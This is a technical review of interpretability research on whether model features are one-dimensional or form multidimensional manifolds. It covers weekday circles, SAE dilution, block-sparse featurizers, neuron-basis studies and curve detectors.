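Joshua Engels and colleagues proposed a statistical criterion in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of the possible inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture. They are separable if they are statistically independent:

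p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

They are a mixture if b is zero for some share w of the inputs, so that only a varies there:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) q(a, b)

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and q covers only points that the first term does not. The feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as a possible example of separable coordinates. "Breed of dog" would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because only one of those directions is active at a time. A continuous circle isn't separable, because whichever way we turn the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other. It also isn't a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

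Whether a curved cluster counts as one feature or several depends on the inputs as well as the network. For example, latitude and longitude are independent only if the places in the text fill a rectangle on the map. Coastlines and borders make the two dependent, so a network that stored them as separate numbers could still appear to have one irreducible feature.

Taken literally, the definition also fails for the weekdays. If each day were a single exact point, a line through any two of the points would hold two sevenths of the days, which makes the set a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the two conditions with matters of degree. The separability index is

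S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one group of coordinates reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. It is zero for independent coordinates. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all directions v and constants c. In a plane, this is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

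With ε = 0.1, two perpendicular rays that are active equally often, but never together, have a mixture index of at least 0.5. Points spread evenly around a circle have an index of about 0.22, because a straight band near the edge contains that fraction of them. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon have an index of 0.29. The index therefore distinguishes a smooth ring from two exclusive features much better than from seven separate clusters.

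The indices also do not distinguish a loop from a bent line. Like a loop, an arch has coordinates that depend on each other, and no narrow band contains most of it. A single quantity represented along an arch can therefore count as an irreducible two-dimensional feature, even though the arch's intrinsic dimension is one.

### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance. SAEs tend to cover a circle with many latents, each representing a short arc, so the latents for one circle should have similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, leaving out activations where no latent in the group was active, then applied PCA to each rebuilt set and calculated the two indices.

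"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorts about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. Three of the groups show the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The paper ranks the groups by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index, after averaging each index over up to four planes of neighbouring principal components. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

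These ranks are good but not decisive. The researchers had already found the three groups by looking at plots of about 500 groups, and another way of combining the indices moved the months to 105th. They don't know whether other high-scoring groups contain features they failed to interpret. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first encoded how strongly the feature was active. The researchers suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone.

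In Mistral 7B, researchers linked each of 65,536 latents to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. This produced about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. They again found the weekdays and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. The weekday and month circles did contain some intermediate values, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

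### Arithmetic with days and months

A statistical definition cannot show that a network treats a circle as one unit. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on computation, in which a subspace is reducible if it has two perpendicular parts whose effects on the answer add. They didn't adopt it, because it requires choosing a task first, but they tested the circles on two tasks.

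The prompts were 49 questions about days, such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 about months, such as what month is four months from January.

| Model | Correct answers, weekdays (of 49) | Correct answers, months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday questions and 12 of the month questions right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. Llama and Mistral failed at the same arithmetic when the prompt stated it in numbers, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

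To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the word for the starting day or month and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to a circle on which the days or months are evenly spaced. Next, they moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. If the plane contains the information the model uses, the answer should change as if the prompt had named that other day or month.

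In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation with the one from a prompt that named the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the information to the final token.

The fitted map uses the day labels, so it could have imposed a circle that isn't in the activations. The plane from the SAE group provides a check because the grouping used no labels. The researchers measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the fitted plane and −2.01 with the SAE plane. When they applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6, the two answers scored about the same with the fitted plane, with an average difference of 0.029, while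 the SAE plane still gave −2.32.

Engels and colleagues also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius from the center. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They conclude that the model treats the circle as a multidimensional representation in which the angle encodes the day.

This result makes two unrelated coordinates unlikely, but it fits seven narrow features equally well. Suppose later layers choose the day whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. For an activation at radius r and angle θ, the dot product for a day at angle θₖ is r cos(θ − θₖ). Changing r doesn't change which day has the largest dot product, so the answer again depends only on the angle.

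The way the model adds could provide better evidence. If α is the angle of the starting day and β the angle to add, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and sin(α + β) likewise needs both coordinates of the starting day. For a network that adds by this rule, the plane is the natural unit. Small networks trained on modular addition use such rules, but the evidence in Mistral is indirect. At the final token in layer 25, the leading principal components showed no circle for the answer. The researchers subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day and the number of days separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They take this as a sign that the model may use a trigonometric method.

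### What "linear" means

Whether these circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features are mathematically linear, meaning that they add together and scale with intensity. He considers mathematical linearity the deeper property. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights, if features do not add and scale.

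The weekday circle can meet both of Olah's requirements. A sentence about Tuesday and cooking would add a Tuesday vector to a cooking vector, and an ambiguous reference to Tuesday would add a shorter Tuesday vector. Addition works if the circle's plane is nearly perpendicular to the subspaces of other features, although Olah notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense because each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. They object only to the claim that every feature is a single direction.

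Olah compares the rays from zero through the circle's points to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. A probe or steering vector for a single day still works, because that day has a direction. But no set of rays is privileged, since seven directions, twelve or a thousand would describe the plane equally well.

We can't count features by counting the properties a probe can read. A probe can read how similar a point on the weekday circle is to each of the seven days. If these seven readings were separate components of the activation, multiplying each by its day's direction and adding the results would rebuild the point. The sum has the right direction but is 3.5 times as long as the original, because the readings partly repeat one another.

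Olah suggests that continuity is a sign that a set of points forms one multidimensional feature. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, he counts that as some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the "very early" phrase for each day shifted towards the previous day, and the "very late" phrase towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

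These intermediate points show that the model uses the space between the days, but a blend of separate features could also produce them. "Very late on Monday" might activate a Monday feature strongly and a Tuesday feature weakly. We therefore can't tell from the point's position whether the days share one curved feature or have separate ones.

Mathematical linearity, the rule that scaling a feature changes only its intensity and that features combine by addition, may have limits. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four lengths when added to a language model's activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

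Hewitt obtained these vectors by optimising for such effects, so they show what a model can do with a direction rather than what its own activations normally contain. Hewitt anticipates this objection, arguing that averages and SAE directions are no more natural and that optimised vectors steer better. That is a fair challenge to anyone who uses steering to prove linearity, but it matters less for the weekday circle, which the models produce from ordinary prompts and which Hewitt describes as richer structure that is still linearly readable.

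### Two descriptions of the same curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that a family of discrete features and a continuous manifold can sometimes be equivalent descriptions. It describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of the character count in four ways: the activity of ten latents, a position in the subspace that contains the curve, the nearest point on the curve, or the probabilities from a classifier for each count. In the discrete view, the estimate depends on which latents are active and how strongly. In the manifold view, it depends on the position along the curve, and the vector's length indicates the model's confidence.

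In a plane, we can convert one description into the other exactly. Take two neighbouring directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, an angle ω apart. A point at distance ρ from zero and at an angle θ from u₁, between the two directions, is

ρ [ sin(ω − θ) u₁ + sin θ u₂ ] / sin ω

Neither coefficient is negative, and each pair of coefficients corresponds to exactly one pair of values for ρ and θ. For two neighbouring weekdays, ω is 51 degrees, and the point halfway between them on the unit circle has a coefficient of 0.555 for each day.

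The sum of two neighbouring directions cannot follow a curve that bends out of their plane, so the curve that Haiku's latents rebuild has slight kinks near the latents' directions. The equivalence is therefore approximate for the character count, and it improves with more latents.

Seven independent features could represent "Monday or Thursday" by activating both days, but a single angle cannot. In the plane of the circle, the sum of the Monday and Thursday vectors points exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as either vector. If later layers can distinguish this mixture from an uncertain Tuesday or Wednesday, the network must represent information about the days outside that plane. Prompts that leave two distant days equally likely would therefore be a more informative test than prompts about midnight.

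Even if two descriptions are equivalent, one may be easier to use. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that discrete features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking a model into many small pieces and interactions. For example, a researcher who used ten latents each for the character count and the line width would have to consider up to 100 pairs to explain how Haiku compares the two. In the geometric description, each attention head involved just rotates one of the two curves.

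The researchers needed discrete features to find the curves, so they don't argue for abandoning them. They first tried probes and interventions without discrete features and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric description also took them a lot of time, and it required a quantity with known values. A concept such as irony would be much harder to parametrise, and for such concepts there may be no way yet to avoid the extra complexity of a description in discrete features.

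### Can single neurons be the units?

Both descriptions start from directions or surfaces that researchers have to find in the activations. Several studies in 2026 argue that a network's neurons are already readable units. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose hidden units are the neurons. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its own activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers choose the axes of the weekday plane but not the neurons.

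Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a misreading. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

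On this account, many responses that seem unrelated are extensions of an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata changed the architecture of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, without changing its size or training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the improved version 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

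The 90% figure depends on how broadly we define a job and how we treat weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the question of one feature or several arises even for a single neuron. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

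The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Simulating the neurons' strong activations from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing those activations.

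The sparsity result is less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons is readable, an explanation of one token that lists 286,000 of them is still complex.

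Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute instead of what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A few months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. The two papers disagree, but their claims are partly compatible, since a neuron could add one concept at a time but different concepts in different contexts.

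These findings mainly challenge the need for a separate dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. If the neurons are readable, researchers may not have to train a second network to explain the first. Tigges and colleagues name manifolds as an alternative, but only if individual neurons rarely have identifiable roles. Neurons that have identifiable roles can still produce a manifold together.

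Suppose eight neurons respond to hue, with preferred hues zᵢ spaced 45 degrees apart. Each has the activation max(0, cos(z − zᵢ)) and adds that multiple of the vector (cos zᵢ, sin zᵢ) to the residual stream. Their outputs sum to exactly

2 (cos z, sin z)

which is a perfect circle. Every neuron has a simple description, such as "hue near 45 degrees", much like the curve detectors in vision networks. Setting weak activations to zero would dent the circle but not destroy it. At a hue of 22.5 degrees, four neurons are active, and removing the two weaker ones shortens the sum from 2 to 1.71 without changing its angle.

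The two pictures also describe different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has more need for compression, and compression everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers might be able to interpret neurons one at a time but would still need geometry to interpret the residual stream, where most of them look for feature manifolds.

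Neurons cannot account for every curve, however. Many attention heads jointly produce the bends in Haiku's character-count curve, so a description of the MLP neurons alone would not explain them. The neuron studies would conflict more directly with the manifold view if the neurons that write to a known curve had unrelated roles instead of covering neighbouring values. A researcher could test this on the weekday circle by selecting the neurons whose output vectors lie mostly in its plane and checking whether each one responds to a run of consecutive days.

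## Can feature manifolds be found without labels?

Researchers had names for weekdays, years and hues before they looked for their manifolds. A network probably represents other properties that nobody has thought to name. To find those, researchers have to start from activations on ordinary text or images, separate the features that share an activation, and work out which directions belong to the same feature. Some train an ordinary SAE and then group its latents, while others train a different kind of network whose basic unit has several dimensions from the start.

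### Three ways for an SAE to cover a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold to within ε if there is a group of latents, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold. The sum runs only over the latents in the group, dᵢ is a latent's direction and zᵢ(x) is its coefficient. The same latents are active all along the manifold, and their coefficients give the position on it.

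In shattering, each latent is active only on its own patch, so moving along the manifold switches off one latent and switches on the next. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, the active group changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of latents far exceeds the embedding dimension. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately in all three cases, so low reconstruction error doesn't show which one applies.

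Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structuring Sparsity* that sparsity favours narrow latents over capture. Capturing a circle takes two active latents at almost every point. If an SAE instead spaces ten latents evenly around the circle and activates only the nearest one, it still accounts for about 97% of the variance, or 99% with 20 latents. An SAE with enough latents can therefore halve the number that are active while losing little accuracy.

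Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from four conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, which need not pass through zero.
- Some group of k latents spans that subspace exactly.
- No two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine above μ, where μ is less than 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealised encoder then captures the manifold to within a constant times λ. At each step, it picks the latent that best matches the remaining error, then recalculates all the coefficients. The third condition keeps it from picking a latent outside the group.

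These conditions are strict. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, and for a curve that fills six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, it must be below 1/11. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues grouped latents linked by cosines of at least 0.5. The second condition also assumes that training has produced the right latents.

A standard SAE also differs from the idealised encoder because it computes all its coefficients in one pass and allows no negative ones. Without negative coefficients, two latents can cover only a wedge of the plane containing a circle. Three can cover the whole plane, but at least one pair of them will have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, which violates the third condition. The theorem is best read as describing what a good dictionary would make possible.

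### A test with 48 known manifolds

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, then made each activation by adding points from four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

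Because they knew each manifold's true contribution, they could pick the few latents whose directions explained most of it and measure how well those latents alone rebuilt it. The SAE captured manifolds best with an intermediate number of active latents. It split manifolds across unrelated groups when fewer were active, and used many redundant latents for each point when more were.

The best number of active latents is less clear. The capture score peaked near four, but the manifolds' embedding dimensions average 2.6, so spanning four manifolds at once should take ten or eleven latents. The statistical links between latents, which the grouping method below relies on, were cleanest with 8 to 16 active. The test was also fairly uncrowded. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, so the manifolds could just have fitted into the 128 available dimensions without overlapping,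 although they did overlap because their orientations were random.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They tested the SAEs on nine features, including weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours, again adding latents one at a time. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the manifolds' embedding dimension, before levelling off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

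Individual latents give a partial and sometimes odd view of a diluted manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to a year's decade and others that respond to its last digit. A last-digit latent is active once every ten years, so it doesn't cover a single patch of the curve of years.

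The average may overstate the dilution somewhat, because the examples for two of the nine features, formality and sentence length, came from natural text that also varied in other ways. Some of the extra latents could encode that other variation. But the SAEs also divided the year and weekday manifolds among many latents, even though those examples came from templates.

Comparing different SAEs was more encouraging. Their individual latents matched poorly, but on any given manifold their coefficients arranged the points in much the same way.

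### Grouping latents by when they are active

Recovering a manifold from a diluted SAE means finding the latents that represent it among tens of thousands. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this can fail whether the SAE captures the manifold or shatters it. Two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and latents on opposite sides of a shattered circle point in opposite directions.

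A latent's direction also doesn't indicate when it is active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write the average interaction between two latents as a product of three factors: the cosine between their directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their coefficients when both are active. If two latents are never active together, their interaction is zero no matter how similar their directions are.

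Simple counts of how often latents are active together have problems of their own. A latent that is active on almost every input occurs together with everything. Latents for "snow" and "sledge" might occur together only because each tends to accompany a third latent for winter. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and give each pattern of activity the probability

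p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between two latents, with all the others held fixed. If latent j is active rather than inactive, the odds that latent i is active are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ), so a coupling of 0.5 raises them about sevenfold. In the example, "snow" and "sledge" would have a coupling of zero once the model includes the winter latent.

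The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. In capture, the latents are active together and the couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, one latent's activity rules out the others', so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method ignores the signs when it forms groups, so latents that exclude each other can still be grouped together. It then applies PCA to each group's coefficients and checks whether a few components explain most of the variance.

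Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three features most clearly. Similarity of direction did not separate them, though it has recovered weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral. The test was small, and because the simpler measure also did well, it is unclear whether the Ising model is worth the extra work.

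On a whole SAE with 32,768 latents, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that the method can find real structure, but not how many of its groups are spurious. Dilution is the hardest case for the method because mixed couplings don't form clear groups. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution".

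### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel and colleagues build the geometry into the network instead. They start from the additive model and further assume that each feature's manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. Their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) represent each subspace by a block of b directions. The simplest version works as follows:

1. A linear encoder turns the activation into many blocks of b coefficients, which can be negative.
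2. The BSF calculates each block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
4. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining coefficients, as in an SAE.

With b = 1, this is an SAE that allows negative coefficients. With larger blocks, using a second or third direction within an active block carries no extra penalty, so there is less reason to divide a circle into arcs. The norm measures how strongly a feature is present, and PCA on the block's output shows how the feature varies.

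Fel and colleagues also tried two variants. The Grassmannian BSF keeps the directions within each block perpendicular to each other and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso BSF subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm, which removes weak blocks without fixing how many remain.

They justify the design with a probability model. If a feature that is present is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball in its subspace, the most probable explanation of an activation x minimises

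½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. A solid ball is not a curve, so nothing in this model favours a curve over a filled disc or three separate clumps. BSFs search for subspaces, and any ring or arc inside a block comes from the data.

Fel and colleagues ran a controlled test with 128 artificial features in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time. Half were straight segments and half were curved. Giving every feature its own axes would take about 237 dimensions, so this test was much more crowded than the one with 48 manifolds. The researchers matched each feature to the single block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed.

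The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, against a ceiling of 0.99. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature had embedding dimensions. SMixAE, another method with multidimensional units, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative coefficients and selected blocks separately for each activation. However, the artificial data followed the BSFs' assumptions exactly, so the test shows that BSFs can undo the kind of mixture they are designed for, but not whether real activations are such mixtures.

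### How many dimensions does a block use?

Real activations have no known answer to compare with, and accuracy alone cannot determine the block size because larger blocks always rebuild activations better. Fel and colleagues therefore measured description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. This count includes the active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

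Blocks save bits mainly because there are fewer items to list. Listing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, listing the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Larger blocks also have more coefficients to record, so beyond some size they no longer save bits.

In the last layer of DINOv3, an open vision model, Grassmannian BSFs gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Their best block size was between two and four. For the simplest BSF, the best size was between one and three, so single directions (blocks of size one) were sometimes best. Block sizes near the best one did almost as well, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks help in general than that any exact size is best.

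They then gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used, mainly by its stable rank, which is roughly the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four. In their blog post, they conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to be two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that this may reflect the three-dimensional scenes that images show.

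Effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, can be much higher than stable rank. A block with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.133 along each of the other 15 has a stable rank of 3 but an effective rank of about 11.5. Fel and colleagues report that the effective rank of 16-dimensional blocks was about 60% to 66% of the maximum, or roughly ten dimensions, for two of the three BSFs, and about three dimensions for the group lasso BSF. It is safer to conclude that a few directions dominate a typical block. Neither measure gives the intrinsic dimension, and both include any variation in the feature's strength.

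It is often easy to recognise what a block contains. One runs from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets, which could be one feature with a range of values or two vegetables that share a block. To find blocks that respond to lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions, then ranked the blocks by how closely their output followed the sun's position. One block tracked brightness and another tracked shadow, regardless of the object in the scene. Training used no labels, but the researchers needed the sun's position to identify these two blocks.

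### Regions with their own axes

Mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) divide activation space into regions instead of looking for features that add together. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted them to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. An MFA describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its local axes, z gives the position along them and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres and axes together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The researchers chose 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten axes.

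Some regions were broad, such as one for film genres, whose axes separate different kinds of film. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose axes separate the contexts in which it appears. Most of Llama's regions remained broad even when there were 32,000 of them, while Gemma's were more often narrow and tied to particular tokens.

A large curved manifold has to span several regions, which a researcher would have to join, much as with SAE latents. Shafran and colleagues, for example, found separate regions for happiness and surprise within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. They asked a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%.

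The main weakness of mixtures is that they handle freely combining features inefficiently. If any of seven weekdays can occur with any of twelve months, a sum needs 19 vectors, one for each value, but a mixture needs 84 regions, one for each combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for methods that represent activations as averages of learned points. If each activation is the sum of a point from one manifold and a point from another, in perpendicular subspaces, then points close to the activations must be separated from the first manifold by almost the length of the second feature's contribution.

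Measurements support this. On Fel and colleagues' artificial sums, an MFA scored only 0.38. The score rose to 0.88 when they kept its subspaces but added up what each one contributed, so the MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them incorrectly. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues' MFA explained about 55% of the variance, compared with about 85% for most of their SAEs.

Shafran and colleagues argue that MFAs are easier to interpret than SAEs. Weighted by size, 96% of an MFA's description of an activation was interpretable in context, against 29% for SAEs. The comparison is uneven, though. An MFA's description has only two parts, a centre and an offset, and the researchers judged the offset by whether nearby activations shared a concept, whereas they judged SAE latents by whether an existing written description fitted the text. MFAs may also have scored higher because a region's general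 topic is easy to name.

### Latents made of squares

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents of the form

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are perpendicular directions. With two equal weights, z is proportional to the squared distance from zero in a plane, so it has the same value all around a centred circle. One latent can therefore detect the whole circle. The squares also make it unable to distinguish x from −x.

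Dooms and colleagues tested these networks on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. When they limited how many squares the latents could combine, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents in layer 18. Without the limit, most latents used all the available dimensions. The low dimension therefore came largely from the limit, though the limited latents were easier to interpret.

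They also compared networks trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the subspaces that the whole dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Some of this agreement is expected, since any network that reconstructs activations well must cover the directions with the most variance. Still, the comparison suggests that a method's assumptions affect how it divides the space more than which space it covers.

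Block size, the number of local axes and the limit on squares are all assumptions that affect what a method finds. A BSF with three-dimensional blocks has to split a curve that spans six dimensions, and it may put two features that often occur together into one block. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, and they describe any such method as a hypothesis about how activations arise. A method's output is therefore weak evidence for the assumptions built into it, unless methods with other assumptions do worse on the same data.

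### Curve detectors, from neurons to one block

Researchers have described the curve detectors of the image classifier InceptionV1 in three ways, which shows how much the choice of unit matters. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons in one early layer that each respond to a different range of curve orientations. A neuron's response weakens gradually as the curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation, regardless of brightness, texture or colour.

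In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents for orientations that the curve detector neurons covered poorly. This suggests that the network has a larger family of curve detectors, some of which can't be found by looking only at neurons.

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found that a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. They divided this loop into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three harmonics account for 89% of the loop's variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees, and they propose that this explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse.

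To check whether the higher harmonics were an artefact, they sent a plain circle with added noise through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each harmonic. The last row is calculated for many evenly spaced detectors, each with a triangular response that falls to zero 50 degrees from its preferred orientation.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
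| Network's response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's output | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Plain circle with noise, through the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Evenly spaced triangular detectors | 46 | 31 | 16 | 5 |

The plain circle produces almost no higher harmonics, so the network's higher harmonics don't come from noise or the BSF. But the triangular detectors produce higher harmonics in about the same proportions as the network, and any family of evenly spaced detectors with responses narrower than a cosine will trace a loop that has them. The harmonics may therefore be another description of the narrow responses that Cammarata and colleagues had already measured in single neurons.

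The block shows that a single 16-dimensional subspace can contain the whole family, which wasn't obvious from the neurons or the SAE latents. It doesn't show that the network uses the family as one feature, which depends on whether the next layer's weights combine the detectors smoothly across orientations or pick out particular ones.

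## Does the model use the shape when it computes?

A network's activations can form an orderly shape that the network doesn't use. In GPT-2, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a circle, but the model cannot do weekday arithmetic. To find out whether later layers depend on a shape, researchers have to change the activations or examine the weights applied to them.

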